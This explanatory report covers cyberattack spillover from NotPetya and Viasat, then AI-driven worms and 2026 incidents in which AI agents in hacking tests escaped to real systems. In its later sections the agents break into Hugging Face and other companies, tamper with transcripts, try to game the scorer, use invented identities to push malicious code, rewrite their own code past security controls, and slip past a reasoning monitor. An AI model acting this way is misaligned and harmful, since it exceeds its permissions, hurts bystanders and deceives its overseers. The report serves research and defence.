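A cyberattack can harm bystanders even if it doesn't use self-copying code. On 24 February 2022, about an hour before Russian troops invaded Ukraine, attackers disabled tens of thousands of satellite modems across Europe. The modems used a network owned by the American company Viasat, whose customers included Ukraine's armed forces. Viasat found that the attackers had entered the part of the network its staff used to manage the modems, then sent commands that overwrote the modems' memory. SentinelLABS identified a data-wiping program, AcidRain, that was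 probably involved.

The German manufacturer Enercon used the same satellite network to monitor its wind turbines. It lost the ability to monitor or reset about 5,800 of them remotely. These turbines, in Germany and elsewhere in central Europe, had a combined capacity of 11 gigawatts. They kept generating electricity automatically, but technicians had to visit the sites to replace modems. The United States, Britain and the European Union blamed Russia that May.

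Limits on self-spreading would not have helped here. The modems in Germany failed because they received commands from the same place as the modems in Ukraine. The attackers may have been able to choose modems by country, but it is not publicly known how precisely they could do so or whether they tried.

### Whether the insurers had to pay

NotPetya cost the insurance industry just under $3.3 billion, according to Artemis' *Merck & silent cyber impacts drove Petya industry loss*. Reinsurance News reported that two victims accounted for over 80% of the loss, and that about 85% of it fell on property policies not written for cyberattacks. Insurers had priced those policies for risks such as fires and floods, but the policies might also have covered an attack by Russian military intelligence.

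Several of Merck's insurers refused to pay. Property policies normally exclude war, because a war can ruin so many customers at once that no insurer could cover them all. Merck's policies excluded losses from "hostile or warlike action" by a government, and its insurers argued that NotPetya was such an action.

Merck claimed more than $1.4 billion from its insurers. It won in the trial court, where the judge noted that insurers had long known about state cyberattacks and had not changed the wording to exclude them. Eight insurers were still contesting $699,475,000 when the appeal was decided in May 2023, according to *N.J. Appeals Court Rules War Exclusion Doesn’t Apply to NotPetya Attack* (Sams, 2023). The appeal judges also sided with Merck, writing that excluding the loss would have "stretched the meaning of 'hostile' to its outer limit".

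Courts read insurance exclusions narrowly, and these judges thought the phrase required more than ill will, according to the law firm K&L Gates (2023). They held that the exclusion did not apply to a cyberattack on a nonmilitary company, whether a government or a private group was behind it (PropertyCasualty360, 2023). Better proof of Russia's role would therefore not have helped the insurers.

New Jersey's Supreme Court agreed to hear a further appeal, but the parties settled in January 2024, the day before the hearing, as Bloomberg Law's *Merck $1.4 Billion Cyberhack Settlement Ends ‘Warlike’ Act Claim* (2024) reported. The terms are confidential. Mondelez settled a similar dispute in October 2022 with Zurich, whose policy expressly covered damage to data from malicious code, according to Leader's Edge. That left the two Merck decisions as the only case law, Zywave notes, and neither binds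 courts outside New Jersey.

Insurers have since rewritten the exclusions. From 2020 Lloyd's of London, the insurance market, required property policies to state clearly whether they covered cyberattacks. From 31 March 2023 it also required separate cyber policies to exclude state-backed attacks that seriously impair a country's ability to function. Those cyber policies must explain how the insurer and the customer will decide which state was responsible.

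One of the model clauses written for the Lloyd's market makes an exception for "bystanding cyber assets", which are computers outside the impaired country that the attack also affects. Under that clause, an insurer might refuse to pay for a multinational's computers in Kyiv but would have to pay for those in New Jersey. Other model clauses have no such exception, so whether a company hit by a worm accidentally is covered could depend on which clause its policy contains.

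Under the new wording, an insurance payout can also depend on who is blamed for the attack, which it did not in the Merck case. Governments took almost eight months to blame Russia for NotPetya, and a company that has to rebuild 40,000 computers cannot wait that long. Some of the clauses let an insurer rely on a reasonable inference until a government makes a statement, which is quicker but can lead to another dispute over the evidence.

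### What the law of armed conflict requires

Two rules in the law of armed conflict are directly relevant to worms. *Distinction* requires attackers to aim only at military objectives, and prohibits weapons whose effects they cannot limit to such objectives. *Proportionality* prohibits an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. Both rules depend on what the attackers could foresee, so the eventual losses do not by themselves prove a violation.

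On its face, NotPetya violated the law-of-war principle of distinction, since the attackers sent data-wiping malware to ordinary businesses through tax software. Stuxnet is harder to judge because its payload was selective and the copies that reached bystanders mostly did nothing, but its makers could not control where those copies went.

The rules apply only during an armed conflict. Russia and Ukraine had been fighting in eastern Ukraine since 2014, so there is a good case that the rules applied to NotPetya. The judges in the Merck case described the attack as outside any armed conflict, but they were interpreting an insurance policy. The United States and Israel were not openly at war with Iran when Stuxnet spread, and lawyers still disagree about whether the sabotage alone started an armed conflict in the legal sense.

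The main protections for civilians also apply only to an "attack", which traditionally means violence that hurts people or damages things. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (Nayak, Malik and colleagues, 2026) notes that the experts who wrote the Tallinn Manual, the best-known guide to the law on cyber operations, could not agree whether an operation counts if a system only stops working. On a strict view, wiping 45,000 of Maersk's PCs might not count as an attack, because they worked again once somebody had reinstalled Windows.

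The proportionality rule has a similar gap. It weighs civilian deaths, injuries and damage to property, but usually not lost profits or inconvenience, which are the harms a worm spreads most widely. The $7.3 billion that customers may have lost would therefore hardly count, and neither would most of the cancelled appointments in England.

Outside armed conflict, a state still may not use force against another or coerce it in its internal affairs. Many governments also hold that some cyber operations violate sovereignty, although Britain has said it sees no separate rule against this. A state is responsible when its own agencies break these rules. Nayak and colleagues explain that if the GRU carried out the operation, nobody would have to prove that Moscow directed it, because the GRU is part of the Russian state. But no court can try the matter unless Russia agrees, and a foreign government's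 immunity usually blocks lawsuits by companies.

#### Reviews before release and norms in peacetime

Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty, requires states to review whether a new weapon would be lawful before they use it. Russia has joined the treaty, but the United States and Israel have not. The American military still reviews its weapons as a matter of policy. States do not have to publish these reviews, and Nayak and colleagues found no public review of an AI cyber weapon.

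A worm would be difficult to review properly, because a reviewer can look for an expiry date or a target check in the code but cannot measure the worm's reproduction number in advance. Even so, an honest review would almost certainly have found that NotPetya did not check which country a computer was in.

In 2015 a United Nations group of government experts agreed on 11 voluntary norms for how states should behave in peacetime, and the General Assembly called on states to be guided by them. The norms include protecting supply chains, reporting software flaws responsibly and preventing the spread of malicious tools. The attack through M.E.Doc plainly went against the norm on supply chains, and the NSA's long silence about EternalBlue is hard to reconcile with the norm on reporting flaws.

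Under another norm, states should not "intentionally" damage critical infrastructure that serves the public. Much of the damage this kind of software does is unintentional, so the norm doesn't cover it. A government whose worm accidentally shut down a foreign hospital could say it had kept to the norm.

### What governments did about it

In December 2017 the White House blamed North Korea for WannaCry and called the attack "careless and reckless". Two months later, Britain and the United States blamed Russia's military for NotPetya, and the United States promised "international consequences". The UK Foreign Office's *Foreign Office Minister condemns Russia for NotPetya attacks* attributes the worm's spread beyond Ukraine to its "indiscriminate design", which faults the attackers for how they built it, whatever they intended.

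The victims also took public measures that CCDCOE does not record. In March 2018 the United States imposed sanctions on the GRU and several of its officers, citing NotPetya as one reason. In July 2020 the European Union sanctioned the GRU unit it held responsible. These measures probably had little effect on Russia, since the GRU had been under American sanctions since 2016 and its officers are unlikely to keep savings in the EU.

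In October 2020, an American grand jury in Pittsburgh charged six GRU officers over NotPetya and other operations, including attacks on Ukraine's power grid and the 2018 Winter Olympics. According to the indictment, NotPetya caused almost $1 billion in losses at just three American victims: a FedEx subsidiary, a large drug company and Heritage Valley, a hospital group in Pennsylvania. Heritage Valley's staff lost the use of systems for radiology, cardiology and surgery for about a week.

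None of the six has stood trial, and Russia does not extradite its citizens. The charges put a detailed accusation on record and may keep the six from travelling, but they did not compensate Heritage Valley.

### Proposals for restraint

Under several proposals, states would continue cyber operations but take more care. In 2021 Perri Adams, Dave Aitel, George Perkovich and JD Work argued in Lawfare that governments should test their tools thoroughly, limit what the tools do automatically and prevent other intruders from using the access they create. They made the last recommendation in response to Hafnium's web shells. Britain's National Cyber Force said in 2023 that its cyber operations are "accountable, precise and calibrated", but it publishes too little for outsiders to check.

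The Cipher Brief argued that NotPetya's makers could have confined the worm, but only with a great deal of planning and very good intelligence. That is true only of a precise limit, because a crude one like CanisterWorm's language check doesn't need as much of either.

Nayak and colleagues propose putting more of this into law. Panels reviewing autonomous cyber weapons would include independent experts and send their findings to the Red Cross, and parliaments would have to approve any weapon whose settings allow civilian targets. A state would also be responsible for whatever an autonomous cyber weapon did within its authorisation, even if no person had chosen the victim.

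Johansmeyer thinks the fear of spillover is exaggerated. In his article for the Irregular Warfare Initiative, he estimates that NotPetya cost Russia about $245 million, a tiny share of its economy, and points out that victims outside the conflict did not respond publicly in any meaningful way. He concludes that governments should reconsider their reluctance to use such weapons. His estimate is very rough. He calculated what Maersk and Merck lost as a share of revenue, applied this to Rosneft and Sberbank, and then took 20% of the result, a fraction he admits is arbitrary. But even a loss three times as large would not have troubled the Russian state.

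He is less convincing when he takes the weak response as a sign that the harm was small. Governments may instead have held back because they had no good way to retaliate. In *Russia Blamed for ‘Costliest Cyberattack in History’*, Meyer (2018) observed at the time that nobody wanted a full-scale cyberwar because everybody was vulnerable. If that was the reason, a much worse attack might also go largely unpunished. Although $10 billion is little to the world economy, national averages also hide serious harm to individuals, such as a patient whose cancer appointment is cancelled.

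States have faced very little punishment for harming bystanders, which is a problem for proposals that rely on it. Self-interest may be the better incentive. After Stuxnet spread too far, its makers lost the use of stolen certificates and several secret exploits, without any foreign government having to act.

### A score for human control

Nayak and colleagues also try to measure how much control a state keeps over a cyber weapon. They give each operation a score from 0 to 1 on five questions and combine the answers:

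M = 0.25U + 0.25P + 0.30O + 0.10T + 0.10A

U is how well the state understands the weapon's behaviour, P how well it can predict the targets, and O whether it can override the weapon once it is running. T is how much time it has to step in, and A is whether anybody can audit the weapon's actions afterwards. The passing mark depends on the target:

M* = 0.70π + 0.30(1 − 1/k)

Here π is the probability that the most civilian-looking target is civilian, and k, set at 15, is the lowest acceptable ratio of military advantage to civilian harm. The passing mark is 0.875 if π is 0.85, and 0.98 for a wholly civilian target.

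All eleven real operations fail by a wide margin. Volt Typhoon, a long Chinese intrusion into American infrastructure, gets the highest of their scores, 0.66. Stuxnet gets 0.44, the Viasat attack 0.24, NotPetya 0.23 and WannaCry 0.20. A hypothetical defensive system with a stop button, logs and a public legal review gets 0.91.

The ranking looks about right, but the scores are less precise than their two decimal places suggest. Nayak and colleagues say that they chose the weights and scores for illustration and that no court has adopted a ratio of 15. They had no panel of human experts, but as a partial check they had three copies of a language model score the cases separately. The copies' scores were close to one another and lower than the researchers' for every real operation, but the copies also failed the imaginary system, at 0.80–0.82. Three copies of one model are likely to share misconceptions,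 so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three people would be.

Some of the scoring does not follow the paper's own rules. A weapon with no way to abort it should get 0 for override, yet NotPetya gets 0.29, the same as Stuxnet, although the paper says NotPetya had no built-in abort. Where public evidence is missing, the researchers give the lower score and say that this works against their finding. But their finding is that every operation scores too low, so lower scores support it. They leave out SolarWinds because people directed it, but they include Volt Typhoon, which people also directed.

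A more basic problem is that the formula can approve attacks on civilian targets. A weapon with perfect scores on all five questions would get 1.0, above the passing mark of 0.98, even for an attack on a hospital treating only civilians. The law of armed conflict forbids that attack however well the attacker controls the weapon.

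## AI-driven worms in the laboratory and AI agents that left their tests

WannaCry and NotPetya could break into computers only by methods their makers had programmed. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes a worm that plans a new attack for each computer it finds. Researchers at the University of Toronto and elsewhere built the worm and released it on an isolated test network. It plans its attacks with an *open-weight* language model, which anyone can download and run on their own hardware, so no company can cut off the worm's access to it.

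### How the Toronto worm spread

The model dates from 2025 and fits on a single graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that runs most large AI models. Models this small tend to lose track of long tasks, repeat attacks that have already failed and write faulty code. Guan and colleagues compensated with ordinary software that divides each attack into stages, records what the worm has found and switches approaches when one stalls.

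When the worm takes over a computer with a suitable GPU, it can install the model there. Copies on weaker computers send their prompts to that machine. The victims supply the computing power, so further infections cost the attacker nothing. Copies also share any passwords they find, which helps them log in to other computers, much as NotPetya did.

The test network had 33 virtual machines, each with at least one planted flaw. The researchers ran the worm 15 times for seven days each. Every run started from one infected machine, and the researchers did not intervene. On average, the worm identified 31.3 flaws, gained administrator access to 23.1 machines and started a working copy on 20.4 of them, or 62% of the network. In two runs, the chain of copies reached a seventh generation.

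Only 44% of the worm's attempts to break in succeeded. In two-thirds of the failures, the worm had identified the right flaw and a suitable technique, but its code was faulty. Other copies could try again, though. If every attempt had the same chance, at least one would succeed 69% of the time in two attempts and 82% in three, so an unreliable worm can still take over most of a network if nobody interferes.

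Once the worm had broken in, it copied itself 88% of the time, largely because the researchers had given it tools for this. The main runs also skipped a difficult step, getting the model running on a captured machine, because all the copies shared one pool of GPUs to save hardware. In a separate test of that step, the worm succeeded in 22 of 32 attempts.

### Why a single fix no longer stops the worm

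WannaCry could not spread to a computer that had Microsoft's fix for EternalBlue. The Toronto worm can still infect such a computer if it finds any other weakness there, such as a default password or a careless setting, which a software update may not correct.

The worm can also exploit flaws that became public after the model's training. The researchers set up three more machines with flaws disclosed in April and May 2026 and gave the worm access to public information about them. It gained full control in 41 of 67 attempts. For two of the flaws, a single document with exploit instructions was enough. The test therefore measured how well the worm applies published exploits, not whether it can discover unknown flaws. Published exploits may be enough for a worm, since many owners are slow to install fixes, as WannaCry showed.

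A worm of this kind is also harder for its makers to limit. Stuxnet had an expiry date, and nothing in Stuxnet could rewrite it. Guan and colleagues did not instruct their worm to change its own program, but it did so several times after failed attempts, sometimes to get past local security controls. They concluded that protections on the machine where the agent runs cannot count as a boundary, because the agent controls them. An expiry date or a target check inside the worm might not survive either, because the model could treat it as another obstacle.

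The researchers kept their containment outside the virtual machines, where the worm could not reach it. Because the worm could alter the code that wrote its logs, they also examined each machine directly to count infections.

Defenders have fewer ways to intervene from outside. The Toronto worm has no single command server to seize, and no web address that defenders could register to stop every copy, as Hutchins did with WannaCry. Guan and colleagues' claim that disabling any subset of the infected machines would not neutralise it seems too strong. A copy without a GPU cannot plan anything unless it can reach a machine that has one, and only five of the 33 machines counted as GPU machines. If defenders had disconnected those five and blocked outside connections, the other copies would have kept running but could not have planned new attacks. A later worm might get round this by using stolen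 accounts with AI companies, which the Toronto researchers deliberately excluded.

### Missing defences and very large files

The Toronto network was much easier to attack than a real one. Every machine had a flaw and could reach every other machine, and none ran antivirus or other active defences. Guan and colleagues say they measured how well the worm reasons about individual weaknesses, not whether it could find a few weak machines among many secure ones or avoid detection. They gave the worm no features for hiding, so it produced repeated patterns that ordinary monitoring could have caught.

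The worm was also slow, taking about five days to reach half the network, while NotPetya crossed Maersk's network in minutes. Each target took hundreds of calls to the model. The number of infected machines rose at a roughly steady rate at first, although the growth equation predicts acceleration, perhaps because the network was so small that the easy targets ran out as the copies multiplied. A test on 33 machines is too small to show how such a worm would grow across thousands.

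Five days would give administrators time to react, but only if somebody is watching. Faster hardware and more efficient models will shorten that time.

Other researchers have tested parts of the same process. Pan and colleagues at Fudan University reported in 2025 that AI systems could copy themselves without human help. Guan and colleagues cite this as evidence that self-replication is an emerging ability, but note that such studies did not test whether an agent could spread by breaking into a varied network. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) tested hacking and copying together and found that open-weight models could already do both against simple targets. The most advanced models succeeded much more often.

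On 12 October 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a test of whether a model could spread without a data centre. The test used eight simulated Android devices, each with an entry point left open, so the agent hardly had to hack anything. The agent used GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, and had to move from device to device and get a model running on each. It reached all eight devices in four of five trials and seven in the other, according to *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers* in Tom's Hardware.

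GLM-5.2 installed a far smaller model on the devices, not a copy of itself. The larger model takes up more than a terabyte, too much for the devices, and ran on a separate server throughout. None of the other open-weight models in the test, including those small enough to fit on the devices, could complete the sequence without GLM-5.2's direction.

Anthropic also ran a mid-sized model across 15 cheap Android television boxes, which together produced 0.39 tokens (pieces of words) per second. At that speed, a hundred-word paragraph takes more than five minutes. Anthropic estimated that a small model would need 28 to 51 hours to set itself up on such hardware, and the mid-sized one 71 to 150 hours.

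Tom's Hardware calculates that infecting two million devices would take about 6,300 years of agents' work, even at 28 hours each, but the copies would share that work. If every installation could start another within 28 hours, 21 doublings would be enough, which would take less than a month. Real growth on such weak devices would be much slower, because it took 15 boxes to run one copy of the mid-sized model. Tom's Hardware's stronger objection is that files of many gigabytes and constant traffic between boxes would be very easy to notice. An infected device could download the model from an ordinary public source, which would look less suspicious but involve the same amount of data.

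Anthropic projected that a smaller, more practical model could reach the necessary ability by the end of 2026. It would have around 30 billion parameters (the numbers that make up a model), compared with GLM-5.2's 744 billion. That would narrow the gap in ability but would not make cheap devices any faster. Such a worm would more plausibly spread first on company networks with powerful GPUs, like those the Toronto worm was designed for.

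Agents may also write worms that nobody asked for. In August, Anthropic gave three copies of the same Claude model conflicting goals for rewriting a shared program. The agents released self-replicating malware against one another, according to SecurityWeek's *Conflicting Test Goals Pushed Claude Agents to Deploy Self-Replicating Malware*. Anthropic had designed the experiment to resemble behaviour it had seen in real use.

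### Security tests that reached real systems

AI companies test how well a model can hack by giving it a practice target. They usually switch off the safeguards that would block customers from using the model to hack, because these would hide what it can do. The test environment then has to keep the model away from real systems, and in 2026 several environments failed to do so.

| Who ran the test | What they assumed | State of the boundary | How the activity came to light |
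|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Agents could fetch software packages and nothing else | Agents crossed it | Hugging Face noticed an intrusion; OpenAI linked it to its own agents on 20 July |
| Anthropic, with the testing company Irregular | The test machines were offline | Misconfigured | Anthropic searched its old records in July and August |
| Meta, with Irregular | The model had no internet access | Misconfigured | Unclear |
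| The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) | Agents would use the internet only to get tools | Open on purpose | AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic on 28 July |

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

OpenAI was using ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent must write an exploit for a particular software flaw. The agents had no direct internet access, but an internal server supplied them with software packages. The agents found and exploited previously unknown flaws in that server, according to OpenAI's technical report, and from 8 July 2026 they could reach the public internet.

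Between 10 and 13 July, they broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data. They used login credentials that Hugging Face's users had exposed online and flaws in the platform. They ran commands on 41 of its production machines and gained administrator-level access to part of its infrastructure. They downloaded four private code repositories and took credentials and a limited amount of internal data. The Decoder reports that Hugging Face counted about 17,600 automated actions in two and a half days.

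The known harm was mainly the loss of confidential material and the work of responding. One agent proposed a change to Hugging Face's source code, but nobody merged it. OpenAI reports no effect on its own customers' data. Fortune (2026) reports that Hugging Face first tried to defend itself with another laboratory's model, but the model's restrictions on hacking hindered the work. Hugging Face then used an open-source model from the Chinese company Z.ai.

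#### Why the agents attacked

Of the 898 tasks, 198 have never been solved by any model, and some of those are probably impossible. Agents stuck on such tasks left notes for one another on the package server, and the notes grew into a message board. OpenAI had meant the agents to be completely isolated from one another. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the board (*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

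OpenAI says the agents were looking for the solutions to their tasks. METR thinks they were mainly trying to find out how the scoring program worked. Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had found a way to generate the answers. But their written reasoning shows that they expected the scoring program to check how they had obtained each answer and to disqualify cheats. As METR understands it, OpenAI had not built that check. If so, the agents could have submitted their answers straight away, without accessing Hugging Face.

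METR's explanation fits the messages better, since agents that could already produce the answers had little reason to steal them. But its evidence is limited. Its three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had so many long transcripts that they relied heavily on AI agents to read them, which they describe as often unreliable. Different groups of the agents they were investigating may also have had different aims.

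#### The warnings OpenAI had

OpenAI had several chances to intervene earlier. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, which responders traced to an ExploitGym test, but they advised that the test did not need to stop. On 5 July, after the package server had failed, they discovered that agents had gained administrator control of it. They took it offline and blocked the routes they had found. They let the tests resume on 7 July, but by the next day agents had found another way out.

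That sequence resembles the problem of patching against the Toronto worm. OpenAI closed particular flaws, but the agents still had the same impossible tasks and could still search for other flaws.

Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. It had contacted the FBI before OpenAI realised that its agents were responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer worried about its own data. Another alert led OpenAI to investigate on 19 July, and the next day it found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored. OpenAI (2026) made the incident public on 21 July, 13 days after the agents had reached the internet.

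Monitoring had raised the alarm in June, so the more serious failure was that people misjudged it. OpenAI says the leaders in charge of incident response did not yet understand the message board's significance.

The agents also tried to tamper with the records of their own work. METR found small successful alterations in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors use. The two statements may concern different records, but the alterations could have misled an investigator who had only the transcripts.

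OpenAI argues that the test does not reflect how its products behave. In early experiments, the tendency to attack infrastructure outside the task fell more than a hundredfold when the same kind of test used the settings OpenAI gives its customers. This is reassuring about the products but less relevant to research environments, where companies test their most capable models with those safeguards off.

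### Misconfigured tests at Anthropic, Meta and Google

The Hugging Face incident led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers 141,006 test runs and describes three incidents involving six runs. In each, an agent had to break into a fictional company's system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The agent was told it was in a simulation with no internet access. But a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular had left the machines online, so the agents did not have to cross a boundary to leave the test.

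Anthropic started the search on 23 July and had found the first three incidents by the next day. The two affected organisations it managed to reach had not noticed anything. In August it discovered that the search had missed some transcripts, which contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic (2026) then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

| Model | What it reached | Harm | How it responded to signs that the target was real |
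|---|---|---|---|
| Early Claude Opus 4.6 | Systems of outside organisations | Unauthorised access | Attacked after it had been unable to abort the task |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | A company with the same name as the fictional target | Copied user data and credentials; deleted records | Recognised the company as real and continued |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 15 systems that installed its malicious software package, then a security company's database | Stole credentials | Maintained that everything was simulated |
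| Internal research model | One company's application, after scanning about 9,000 targets | Unauthorised access | Stopped when it concluded that the target was real |

Mythos 5 put its package in a public software library, where it stayed for about an hour before the library's own security system removed it. The security company's scanner installed the package automatically, although the agent was not targeting the company. Like NotPetya's victims, the company was a bystander, because the agent had released something that would run wherever anyone installed it.

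Six runs out of 141,006 is about one in 23,500. That rate depends on how many of the runs had a working internet connection, so it does not show how an agent with one would behave.

#### Whether the models knew

In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to failures of the models, because the agents had written that they were in a simulation. It withdrew that explanation in a later assessment, saying it should not have made such strong claims about what the models believed based on what they wrote. Anthropic also found that the models reasoned about the evidence in a biased way and were willing to risk harm to finish the task.

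The best evidence for this comes from rerunning Mythos 5 from points midway through the incident with altered information. Clearer signs that it was on the real internet made it more likely to acknowledge possible harm but hardly changed what it did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Copies of the model that saw individual results without the rest of the conversation were much more likely to recognise that the results came from a real system.

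The internal model's decision to stop may have been luck. When Anthropic reran the model from earlier points, it usually kept attacking. In its July report, Anthropic had cited this model's restraint as a hopeful sign, although it warned against drawing firm conclusions from three cases.

In a recreation of the test, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. The newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did better but were still willing to do so roughly 30% of the time, and only after writing that the environment was simulated. Because it was in fact simulated, these results are an uncertain guide to what they would do on the real internet.

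Anthropic also checked whether its current monitors would have caught the incidents. The monitors that can block an agent's actions while it works caught them reliably. But a new monitor that reads an agent's reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because it relied on the agent's mistaken reasoning that nothing was real.

#### One testing company, several laboratories

Meta disclosed a similar incident on 5 August. According to The News (2026), Meta said that a configuration error by Irregular gave one of Meta's models internet access and that the model exploited a flaw in an outside service. Mann, in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*, cites people who identified the model as Muse Spark 1.1 and said it had changed another company's internal systems. Irregular called the incident a basic configuration error and said the model had not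 escaped a sandbox, according to Channelwise (2026). The extent of the damage is unclear.

In a separate incident, an OpenAI model in one of Irregular's misconfigured tests attacked a real website because it had the same name as the fictional target. Willison (2026), a programmer who has collected these disclosures on his blog, also quotes reports that Google's Gemini broke into three companies during an Irregular test in May. In one case Gemini guessed passwords, and in the other two it used credentials it had found in a public repository. Google says the model stopped each time it determined that the company was real.

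Google had known about the incidents since July but confirmed them only in September, after the Wall Street Journal asked. Google said they did not warrant disclosure because the model had caused no harm. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how many similar incidents companies have found but not disclosed.

Agents from four laboratories reached real systems during tests run by the same supplier. The contractors that Stuxnet infected connected their clients in a similar way. A laboratory can check its own test environment thoroughly and still depend on how a supplier has set up another.

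### AISI's open connection

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs with seven models, in which agents had to solve a hacking challenge on a simulated network. AISI deliberately gave the agents internet access, so none had to break out. It wanted to test what a capable human attacker could do, and expected agents to use the connection to download tools. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations.

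Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in nine of its 43 runs, or about one in five. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs. The runs were not independent, because some agents found and reused what earlier ones had left behind. Most of the actions were part of one long effort by a single agent.

That agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press a maintainer to accept the change. When somebody objected publicly, it edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. The maintainer refused the code. A member of the public who suspected the code was malicious ran it in an isolated environment, and the agent briefly had access to that environment, according to Willison's blog, which describes AISI's technical paper.

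AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but said that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it. That vigilance was a much weaker protection than a technical barrier. A busier maintainer might have accepted the change, and everyone who installed the next version would then have received it, as M.E.Doc's customers received NotPetya.

The activity began on 25 July. AISI's security team noticed it on the morning of 28 July, when general monitoring showed data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from, and stopped every run within an hour. The team had no monitoring designed for the test, so an agent that used an ordinary connection might have gone unnoticed for longer.

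In some of AISI's runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to conclude that it had to go beyond its limits to solve the challenge. OpenAI's agents also had impossible tasks, and at least two of Anthropic's incidents began when an agent could not reach its intended target. Agents seem more likely to try other routes when the intended one is blocked. But some of AISI's agents misbehaved even though they had everything they needed, so correcting the tasks would not have prevented all the misbehavior.

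*Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) also distinguishes Anthropic's accidental connection from AISI's deliberate one, though the effect on the open-source project was the same whichever mistake let the agent reach it.

### Messages that agents leave for one another

None of these incidents is known to have involved a model copying itself to a victim's computer, but some of the agents passed instructions to others. On 19 July, agents running a different OpenAI model found material that earlier agents had left on the package server. They used it to regain administrator access, even though the earlier runs had ended. Copies of Retadup similarly survived on USB sticks after the police clean-up. One of AISI's agents also left public messages offering to collaborate with others, and later agents used the accounts it had set up.

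Similar traces turned up on public websites in September and October. Researchers reported that OpenAI's agents had attacked the public software library RubyGems in May and had exchanged thousands of messages by editing public wikis. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, then found edits by OpenAI's agents on its sites, along with hundreds of thousands of data queries and failed attempts to exploit a note-taking tool.

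The cryptographer Matthew Green, whom Willison quotes, argues that such behaviour contains both halves of a worm, because a message changes what an agent does and the agent then passes the message to the next agent. If agents that handle people's email and shared documents behaved this way, the message could spread without exploiting any flaw in the computers. Guan and colleagues note that researchers had already shown in 2025 that a self-copying instruction could pass between AI email assistants.

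The OpenAI case is only partial evidence for this. The agents shared a server, had similar training and were often solving the same problem, so they had good reason to follow one another's suggestions. Personal assistants that belong to different people might ignore such messages. The count of 1,200 agents on the message board also can't be used to calculate a reproduction number, because many found the board on their own while searching the server.

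## Building boundaries for AI systems in sensitive settings

Most of the AI agents that reached real systems in 2026 did so during tests, which their operators could stop and rerun. Companies and governments also use AI where a mistake is much harder to undo. A setting is *sensitive* if an AI system there could reveal secrets, injure people or interrupt a service that others depend on.

In June 2025 Anthropic announced Claude Gov, a set of models for American national security agencies that handle classified information. In hospitals, software listens to consultations and drafts the doctor's notes. Security testers give AI agents hacking tools and let them attack practice targets. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), by CISA, the American agency for cyber security and infrastructure, with the NSA, Britain's National Cyber Security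 Centre (NCSC) and other partners, describes more varied uses in industry. Some industrial controllers run small models that detect faults, and larger systems predict when machinery will need maintenance. Companies mostly use language models in their business offices, sometimes on data exported from the plant.

Official advice is more cautious than this practice. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), published jointly with American, British, Canadian and New Zealand agencies, tells organisations to use AI agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, though its introduction acknowledges that agents increasingly operate in critical infrastructure and defence. Detailed rules are still to come, so for now operators have to design much of the boundary themselves. In January 2026 the American standards agency NIST (2026) asked for information on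 how to secure agents. The NCSC published interim advice on 20 August, after the test incidents, and was still working on formal guidance, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*.

### The parts of a boundary

CISA describes a fictional AI system that warns of failures in an industrial generator 30 days ahead. The system needs a lot of data from the plant but doesn't need to control anything, which makes it fairly easy to isolate.

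| Part | For the generator system | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Separate machine | The model runs on its own computer, or on a virtual machine (a simulated computer that shares hardware with others) | A flaw in the software that keeps virtual machines apart |
| Restricted outgoing connections | The computer can contact only a short list of addresses | A listed address passes traffic on to other places |
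| One-way data link | Sensor readings leave the plant and nothing comes back | Somebody adds an ordinary connection for convenience |
| Narrow, short-lived credentials | The system can read temperatures but not change settings, and its access soon expires | Staff give it a broad, permanent account to save trouble |
| Controlled path for updates and files | Staff try each update on a spare machine first | The supplier's update contains something the trial does not reveal |
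| Outside logging | A different computer records what the system does | The system has permission to edit the record |
| Stop control | An operator can cut the system's power and connections | The control depends on software the system can change |

A list of permitted addresses is only as secure as the machines at those addresses. OpenAI's agents could contact only a server for software packages, and they got out through it.

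One-way links can be much stronger, because the best ones rely on hardware. The sending side has a light source and the receiving side has only a light sensor, so no software error can reverse the flow. An acknowledgement would have to travel the wrong way, so the sender cannot confirm that its data arrived and may send everything more than once.

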